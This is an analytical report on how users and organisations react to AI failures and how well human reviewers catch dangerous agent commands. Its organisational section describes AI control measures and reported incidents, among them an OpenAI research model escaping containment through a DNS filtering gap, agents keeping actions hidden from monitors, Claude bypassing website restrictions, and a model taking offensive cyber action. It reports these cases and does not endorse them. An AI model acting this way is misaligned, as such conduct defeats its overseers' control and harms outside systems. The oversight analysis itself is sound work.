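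In their own experiment, 364 people watched a system check 14 images for either military threats or harmful social media content. For most participants it made one mistake, a false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. A single mistake is closer to a brief failure than anything in the 2015 experiments. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. In the military setting, a severe final mistake reduced trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake, but no such difference was statistically significant in the social media setting.

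The formula gives the same result for one failure in 14 wherever the failure falls, so the extra penalty for a late failure looks like overcorrection. The penalty may not last, though, because people who saw the mistake last rated the system before it could give any more correct answers. Some who saw the mistake first changed their minds as the correct answers accumulated, and one wrote of the social media classifier: "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Those who saw a severe military error at the start tended to stay cautious. Giving recent failures more weight can also make sense outside the laboratory, because vendors keep changing their products and an old record may describe a different system.

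People regain trust in an AI system only if they see it succeed. *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Filiz and colleagues in which regular feedback on an algorithm's success rate appeared to reduce aversion gradually. Participants in the belief-updating experiment likewise saw the assistant's answer even when they had chosen to do the task themselves. A user who stops using an agent gets no such feedback and can go on distrusting it long after it has improved. If the user instead keeps delegating but checks the results, they continue to see how the agent performs and will probably have reason to relax the checks again.

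On balance, the evidence doesn't support the claim that a brief failure generally makes people overcorrect. People do hold a fallible machine to a higher standard than a fallible human, especially when that human is themselves, and a foolish or serious mistake can reduce trust in a system more than it should. But when researchers measured expectations step by step, people adjusted them too little, and in the one study of regular agent users, they mostly changed their instructions and checks and kept delegating. Individual reactions to failure are therefore an unreliable way to keep humans in the loop. To settle whether people overcorrect, researchers could recruit established users of an agent, ask how often they expect it to fail and how sure they are, introduce one harmless failure at random, and record users' expectations and checking for several months. If users checked far more than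 their own stated expectations justified, and still did so after a long run of successes, the claim of overcorrection would be right.

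## What organisations do after an AI incident

Organisations might stay cautious after an AI incident for longer than individuals do. A developer who loses confidence in an agent can start checking its work immediately and ease off a month later without telling anyone. An organisation has to respond through a rule, a budget or a technical barrier, and these tend to last until somebody removes them. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all responded to incidents involving AI tools or agents in 2026, but they are technology companies with strong commercial reasons to keep using AI, so their reactions are a poor guide to what a hospital or a benefits office would do.

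### When a response is too large

For an organisation, a new control is excessive if it costs more than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a company makes senior engineers review every change that a colleague wrote with AI help, and the reviews take 10,000 hours a year at $100 an hour, or $1 million a year. If a serious outage costs $5 million, the rule breaks even by preventing one every five years, so a company could be right to adopt it after a single outage, even if the decision looks panicky.

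Even a response that takes little effort can be an overcorrection if it addresses only the last incident. A company whose agent deleted its data might forbid the exact command the agent used but leave it free to delete data in other ways. This gives too much weight to one event and too little to the general risk. A narrow fix is reasonable when the cause was peculiar to that event, so the response should be judged by whether the company looked for related weaknesses before choosing a narrow fix.

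### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for a meeting of engineers on 10 March. The note referred to a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

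Amazon denies most of this. It acknowledges that in one of the outages an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But it blames the damage on its own systems, which let one person's error spread too far, and says none of the outages involved AI-written code. It also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. When Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, asked the company about the *Financial Times* account, Amazon specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off.

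Internal documents make the denial harder to interpret. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the briefing note, and that somebody had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. The broadcaster CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That could mean a senior signature, a slower release or an extra automated test. Treadwell may have proposed a sign-off rule that Amazon never adopted, or Amazon may not regard what it adopted as a new approval requirement. The public evidence doesn't show which. Amazon agrees that it changed its internal guidance after the outage.

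A similar dispute had followed an earlier failure at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In December 2025, engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a service that shows customers their costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the service's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called the event extremely limited and, GeekWire reported, publicly disputed the claim that its AI tools were to blame. The Stack found that the company had also introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. Amazon didn't specify who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by an AI agent. The rule is consistent with Amazon's denial, because a colleague's review can catch a person's mistakes as well as an AI tool's.

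To judge whether a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would have been proportionate, we would need to know how often such changes cause outages compared with other changes:

relative risk = (outages per AI-assisted change) ÷ (outages per other change)

Roytburg reports four serious incidents in one week, and Amazon says AI played a part in one of them. Whether AI-assisted changes were riskier than others depends on how many changes used AI. If half did, AI-assisted changes would be a third as risky as the others, and if a tenth did, they would be three times as risky. Four incidents are also too few to estimate the relative risk reliably. Amazon told The Register, in *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, that it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but it provided no data.

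Staff cuts are another possible cause. Several Amazon engineers told the *Financial Times* that their units faced more urgent incidents each day because of job losses, a claim Amazon disputes. If they are right, a sign-off rule would add work for the senior engineers who remain.

The reported rule also fits the known incident badly. An engineer who follows bad advice from an AI tool can write the faulty change by hand, and a rule for AI-assisted changes might not cover that. Correcting the wiki would do little more than prevent a repeat of the same mistake. Extra friction for critical systems is easier to defend, because it depends on how much damage a change could do and applies regardless of who or what suggested the change. The available evidence is not enough to show that Amazon overcorrected, and it is unclear whether Amazon adopted the measure most open to that criticism.

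### OpenAI's pauses and what replaced them

OpenAI's response is better documented. In July 2026, its models were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from working on research tasks in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided task by task what else could resume.

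By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was responding both to the breach and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. It applied its strictest safeguards to Astra and to work related to cyberattacks. Because the pause was partly a response to a predicted danger, it is weaker evidence of how organisations react to failure alone.

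OpenAI extended its monitoring at the same time. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. One weakness, Fortune (2026) points out, is that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company trains its models in a way meant to reduce this risk.

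These measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. The company's monitoring detected the access, but the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

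OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, rather than just closing the gap in the filter and carrying on. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the agents' discoveries into escapes from virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate. The last has no obvious connection with the September incident, so the search covered considerably more than the failure that prompted it.

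Since the pause ended, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without live internet access. A system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop the output if the system itself breaks down. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on a safety document that OpenAI published in November, the halt no longer depends on each research project building its own shutdown mechanism. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the real internet, the system alerts the security team and pauses the run automatically. In August, OpenAI had described staff making the decision to pause within half an hour. The company has therefore automated more of its emergency stopping, although people still receive the alert.

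OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement-learning run. The proposal is based on the safety cases used in the aviation and nuclear industries, which are detailed arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, so this is a weaker commitment than the ban on internet access.

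OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and acknowledges costly delays to its research. If a company spent $500 million a year on running those models, monitoring would cost another $100 million and would have to prevent at least that much harm each year to be worthwhile. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the harm prevented, so outsiders cannot make this comparison. A control may also be proportionate even if it costs OpenAI more than a breach would, once the losses of other organisations are included.

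The known evidence about the risk suggests that OpenAI did too little before September rather than too much afterwards. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, which indicates a pattern of incidents. In August it had described network controls meant to stop a single compromised task from reaching the internet, but within five weeks a configuration error had let a model through. OpenAI was still installing some of those controls, so the September failure may reflect an unfinished response more than a badly chosen one. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found that agents could keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

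### Anthropic's tests without the live web

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic at first maintained that it did not have to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It had taken other precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also used automated monitors to search the records of recent tests. It found that models had made use of faults in how staff had set up some of the closed environments, but none of these incidents had compromised outside systems.

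In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and while employees were using it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic judged the effects on the sites minimal, so a ban covering every evaluation at first looks like an overcorrection.

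Anthropic found a more serious risk in a separate analysis of incidents during cybersecurity exercises. It edited the record of one session to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that it was acting in the real world. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but took offensive action anyway. Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But developers do ask for such things in evaluations, often before they know how a new model will behave, which is a good reason to be stricter there than elsewhere.

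How much the ban limits testing depends on how well Anthropic can test Claude without the live web. Copies of websites are adequate for many tests, but they may miss problems that appear only on real sites, and a model may detect that a copy is artificial. If the company learned much less about how Claude behaves online, the ban could make later releases riskier. Anthropic has not published a measurement of that loss.

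The ban also covers only part of the problem. It protects outside websites from models under evaluation, but some of the disclosed behaviour occurred when staff were using Claude for their work. Removing access also doesn't teach a model to respect a restriction. By both signs of overcorrection, the ban restricts more than the damage alone would justify, yet doesn't address all the behaviour that caused it. It seems a prudent temporary measure if Anthropic also works on the behaviour itself.

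### What ended and what stayed

| Organisation | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Halt to training and evaluating its most capable models | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Training without live internet access | Still in force in November |
| OpenAI | Central system for stopping models | Still in force in November |
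| Anthropic | Internal evaluations without live web access | Began by October |
| Amazon | Peer review for access to live AWS systems | Announced after the December outage |
| Amazon | Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Reported in March, denied by Amazon |

OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks, but the barriers and monitoring it built during them remained. We would expect this of a prudent organisation. The losses from a halt grow every day, and it adds little protection once staff have found and fixed the flaws. A barrier is less of a burden to keep and continues to protect. But it can also remain after it is no longer needed, because a rule stays in force until someone changes it, whereas a person's caution may fade after a run of successes. OpenAI's new arrangements had lasted only about two months by early December, too short a time to tell whether it will keep them when they slow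 its work.

Few of the measures require a person to approve each action again. Amazon's peer review does, and the disputed sign-off rule would too. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly limited what their models could access and had other AI systems monitor them, with people on the loop to respond to alerts. So an incident can make an organisation much more cautious without restoring the kind of human check that Claude Code users used to perform.

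These cases support the view that organisations respond to serious failures with lasting controls, and none is a clear example of overcorrection. But journalists or the companies chose to publicise them, and a firm that ignored a failure would be unlikely to announce it. Researchers could get better evidence by following many firms for a year or more after an incident, alongside similar firms that had none, and recording what each control cost, what it caught and when the firm dropped it. Surveying the same firms each quarter with the same questions could also help, though a firm that reports requiring human approval may have reviewers who approve everything. Researchers could conclude that organisations overcorrect if firms kept expensive controls that the evidence no longer supported, or that stopped only repeats of the original failure.

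## How many dangerous actions human reviewers catch

Restoring human approval after an incident makes a company safer only if the reviewers stop harmful actions. The share they stop, called the catch rate, is therefore central to the dispute over whether to replace or repair human checks. In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published the results of a large experiment in which human reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of harmful actions.

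### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode blocked:

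| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89 per cent of the commands. Adding the testers' six extra catches brings the total to 943, or 89.6 per cent.

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands auto mode missed were, if anything, harder than average for people to catch.

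About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, and it fits *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor chose the command's position at random, part of the decline may have arisen because testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner and are overrepresented in the late group.

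Anthropic, which sells auto mode, commissioned and reported this comparison. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes miscounting less likely, but auto mode might have done worse on a different set of commands. Some outside evidence supports the figure for auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it, which is close to the 11 per cent it missed in the tester experiment. Apollo's tests give no comparable support for the human figure.

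The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, with nothing of value to lose, so some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, but probably not as careful as a developer whose own customer database is at stake. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a fair estimate for people with little reason to care, but may well be too low for developers protecting their own systems.

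A smaller independent experiment found a much higher rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny each of 18 actions by an assistant handling a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6 per cent of these. Most of the overreaching actions they approved were easy to excuse. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked 68 per cent. But 12 people let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

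Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers, who had to spot one bad command among many harmless ones. Yan's participants read 18 plain-language descriptions in under two and a half minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. They had also just answered questions about what they would want such an assistant to do. Catch rates therefore vary with the task, and the design of the work matters a great deal, as Mitchell and colleagues argue. An employer who plants known errors would bring a real workplace somewhat closer to Yan's conditions, because reviewers would meet bad actions more often.

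### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at ordinary use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had an AI model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first scale measured severity, with overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could set aside damage that users had ordered.

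Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 per cent, and manual approval did worse at every level of severity.

These were real projects, which removes the main objection to the tester experiment, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. The amount of harm in each mode also depends on how often the safety systems flag it:

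harmful sessions as a share of all sessions = (share of sessions flagged) × (share of flagged sessions with harm)

Anthropic published only the second of these shares. If its systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had more serious harm per session, even with the same published figures.

The users also chose their own mode. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval, which would raise the manual figure even if they checked well. The comparison's result is consistent with the experiment's, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the automated check from the effect of who used it and for what.

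### What one review is worth

Even a reviewer who catches some errors may not be worth the time. For a single check on a single action, review pays when:

(chance of harm) × (catch rate) × (loss) > cost of review

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each dangerous command that runs costs $10,000. A review takes 30 seconds of a developer's time, which costs $0.50 at $60 an hour. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, each review saves an average of $1.36 (0.001 × 0.136 × $10,000). A human check is therefore worth having if there is no other check, even though it misses about six in seven dangerous commands.

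Once an automated check is running, a human reviewer adds protection only by stopping commands that the check would have allowed. In Anthropic's experiment these were 6 in 1,053, or 0.57 per cent, which makes the review worth about $0.06.

| Human check | Share of dangerous commands it stops | Value per review | Pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, early in a session | 17% | $1.70 | $2,900 |
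| Alone, on average | 13.6% | $1.36 | $3,700 |
| Alone, after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.50 | $10,000 |
| Added to the automated check | 0.57% | $0.06 | $88,000 |

The last row depends on six commands, so allowing for chance, the true threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about $40,000 to $190,000. Few commands in a typical project could do even $40,000 of damage, so routine human review on top of auto mode is hard to justify on these figures.

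If the developer reviews only the riskiest commands, such as those that touch a live database, and one in 100 of these is dangerous, the threshold falls from $88,000 to $8,800, which a company could easily lose. This supports Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes. The case for review is even stronger at a benefits office, where errors may be far more common than one in 1,000. If a program gets five claims in every hundred wrong and each wrong decision costs a claimant $1,000, even a caseworker with the testers' poor catch rate saves an average of $6.80 per claim, enough to pay for about ten minutes of work at $40 an hour.

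This rule leaves out several things that could change the answer, including the cost of refusing a safe action. Yan's 34 participants refused about 6 per cent of the actions the user's task required. If each such refusal wasted $5 of work, it would add about $0.30 to the average cost of a review, which is five times what the human check adds to auto mode. Anthropic's experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or auto mode would have refused safe ones.

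The rule also uses separate, fixed numbers for the catch rate and the cost of review. But a person who reads more carefully spends more time and probably catches more, and each additional prompt may leave less attention for the next. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action, which would cost $0.13 at a developer's wage. The 13.6 per cent should be paired with the cost of the time Anthropic's testers spent, which was far below $0.50 if most of them clicked immediately.

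An average loss can also mislead, because the six commands that only people stopped might have been the most damaging of all, or the least. A small firm that one disaster would bankrupt has good reason to pay more for protection than the protection saves on average. A principal that counts only its own losses will review too little when strangers bear the harm. The rule also covers only the corrective role of oversight and leaves out the value of a hearing and of accountability.

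### Why people pass errors they could have seen

Reviewers may let errors through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The tester experiment can't show whether this happened, because all the commands appeared to come from an AI agent. The testers might have approved a human colleague's commands just as readily.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher read a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The suggestion was too harsh in versions with four correct answers, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in versions with only one, where the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI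 system had, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away if they thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference (1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for AI).

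Automation bias exists, at least for harsh marks, but it explains only a small part of the teachers' error. The suggested marks were three points off. Even when teachers thought a colleague, not an AI, had made the mistake, and had the correct answers marked in front of them, they were still about half that far from the fair mark after a harsh suggestion and further after a lenient one. The teachers had little at stake, though. Each marked one invented exercise in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and no student would suffer from a wrong mark.

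The bias was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Teachers showed the bias even though they rated the AI grader lower than the human one and were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." An agency therefore can't assume that the caseworkers who most doubt an AI system will be the best at catching its mistakes.

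Reviewers may also make less effort because the AI is usually right. In the simple model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a person can either follow the AI's advice or work to find the right answer, which is worthwhile only when the advice leaves enough doubt. The person always checks a useless AI and has no need to check a perfect one. Between these extremes, a more accurate AI leaves doubt less often, so the person checks less and misses some errors that someone with a worse AI would have found.

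Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good at mathematics. Each recruiter had an AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time, an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, a perfect predictor, or no help. Those with an AI were told how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75 per cent AI, as the model predicts.

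It is much less certain that recruiters with the better AI also made worse decisions. Recruiters with the weaker AI did significantly better only on a measure that also took account of their confidence. The difference in the share of decisions they got right was too small to rule out chance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker system and 74.4 per cent with the better one. Collins doubts that repeating the experiment would produce the same headline result, partly because the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their AI as well as different accuracy figures.

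By the same calculation, a recruiter who always copied the better AI would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, over ten percentage points more than the actual recruiters. The larger problem is that the recruiters still overruled the AI far too often, even while putting in less effort.

The model also helps interpret Anthropic's result. A tester who loses nothing when a dangerous command runs has almost no reason to read it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who would lose $10,000 has an expected loss of $10 on each prompt, which easily justifies spending 30 seconds reading it. If better agents reduce the danger to one command in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $0.10, and even a developer who would bear the full loss might sensibly stop reading.

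### When a person improves on the machine

Radiologists, like recruiters, can make poor use of AI. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring described an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI system alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but seeing its assessments did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the system's predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

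One cause was double counting. The radiologists treated the AI's view as fresh evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had seen. Suppose disease and health are equally likely at first, and a shadow on the X-ray makes disease four times as likely as health, so its probability is 80 per cent. If the AI reports the same odds because of the same shadow, the probability is still 80 per cent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will multiply 4 by 4 and get odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

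Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a general theory of this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their theory, the benefit of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the damage the person does by combining the two badly. If the person and the AI rely largely on the same evidence, the advice adds little. The person should then work alone while the AI is weak and hand over completely once it is strong, with no stage in between where they work together. Reviewing shell commands may be close to this situation, since auto mode also blocked 137 of the 143 commands (96 per cent) that Anthropic's testers caught.

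The standard benchmark for such comparisons is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On a scale very similar to Cohen's d, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when the human was the better of the two (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

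Two tasks from one set of experiments show this pattern. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but the two together only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to believe the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for designers who hope to improve oversight this way.

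Auto mode catches far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so this pattern implies that giving a person the final say would reduce safety. The person had the final say in over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. If instead either the person or the machine can block a command, adding the person can't reduce the number of dangerous commands stopped, but it can cause more needless refusals.

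In Yan's experiment, another 44 participants worked with an AI reviewer that approved eight of the 18 actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved 46 per cent of those seven, so only about half were stopped, even though the reviewer had flagged them all. In auto mode, Claude sometimes asks the user for permission after a block, so the final share of dangerous commands stopped also depends on how users answer. Anthropic's 89 per cent figure doesn't include those answers.

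A more promising arrangement is to divide the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on fact-checking. An AI system, GPT-4o, gave the probability x that a statement was true. The researchers measured V(x), the share of statements that people judged correctly when they saw that probability. Anyone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the rule for a division of labour is:

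let the AI decide if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise ask a person

When the AI was evenly split, people were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the AI. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI even though they could see its answer. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly split. But most of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, not from lack of effort. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

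A second round of the experiment confirmed that dividing the cases worked best:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People, with AI advice | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people without its advice otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people with its advice otherwise | 74.9% |

People were useful because they took the cases where the machine was unsure. Showing them its assessment of those cases added almost nothing.

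In a revision dated August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the results for a much better system, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. Alone, it is right 86.4 per cent of the time. If people made every decision with its advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. The best division of the work would still send people 13.9 per cent of the statements, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone. These estimates assume that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. If they do, better AI has meant that having people review everything lowers accuracy, though asking them about the doubtful cases still helps slightly.

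Agarwal and colleagues counted both kinds of fact-checking error equally, but wrongly approving a dangerous command usually does far more harm than wrongly stopping a safe one. A sensible automated reviewer would therefore refer a command to a person even when it rated the command as probably safe. The person also needs to know something that the machine doesn't. Users of coding agents often do, because they know what they meant to allow. Auto mode misjudged this in most of the failures Anthropic examined.

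For routine commands, the evidence favours the builders, who want an automated check to do the first review. People at ordinary permission prompts catch few dangerous commands, and almost none that a good automated check misses. But Yan's results suggest that better-designed work could raise the human catch rate considerably, so this evidence doesn't justify removing people from rare, expensive or ambiguous decisions. Researchers could settle the matter by collecting several hundred dangerous commands that an automated check had allowed and showing them harmlessly to developers working on their own projects, with the breaks and context that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. With the costs in the worked example, routine human review would be worth keeping only if developers stopped about 45 per cent of these commands, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped 5 per cent.

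## How users of AI agents give up approving each action

Many users of Claude Code had stopped approving most commands before Anthropic published its testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent in August 2026, so that number can't have been their reason. Atomic Object's *Permission Fatigue Is a Security Risk* gives a more ordinary one, which is fatigue from repeated requests. It describes a developer who, at three in the afternoon, allowed the agent's fortieth request of the day without reading it, as with the thirty-ninth. Coding agents are the best-measured case of people giving up a check, because the vendor can count prompts, settings and interruptions, but nearly all the figures come from Anthropic and describe its own products.

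### What users had switched off by June 2026

The main figures that Anthropic published count different things:

| What users did | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% | Prompts |
| Rejected a proposed plan | 39% | Plans |
| Wrote a standing permission for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Bypassed prompts, or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands | 62% | Users |
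| Began with prompts off | 25% | Interactive sessions |

A standing permission lets the agent run a type of command without asking. Five per cent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same in practice. If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who set a standing permission gave up approving almost all commands. The share of users with such permissions was growing by about one percentage point a week.

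Narrow permissions would have limited approval prompts to dangerous commands, but they are hard to get right. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes building templates with more than 80 narrow permissions and spending a week adjusting them. The prompts continued, often for commands that chained several harmless steps together, and in April the developer replaced the whole list with one broad allowance that removed nearly all of the approval checks.

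The 62 per cent figure is weaker evidence because it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. The 25 per cent figure better reflects habit, but it gives more weight to people who start many sessions. Some of those sessions may also have run in an isolated environment, the only place where Anthropic considers it acceptable to skip the prompts.

In March, Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half in about five months. Users may have become less attentive, or better models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

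Users' readiness to reject plans suggests that they save their attention for larger choices. But people can pay attention to a choice and still be swayed by the agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published in October 2026, reports a trial in which fifty professional analysts used a coding agent to study a set of data and recommend a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

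Both options were reasonable, so the analysts made no mistake by agreeing. A coin flip had determined most of their analysis, yet more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Similarly, a developer may read a plan carefully and still let the agent decide most of what is in it.

### From approving to watching

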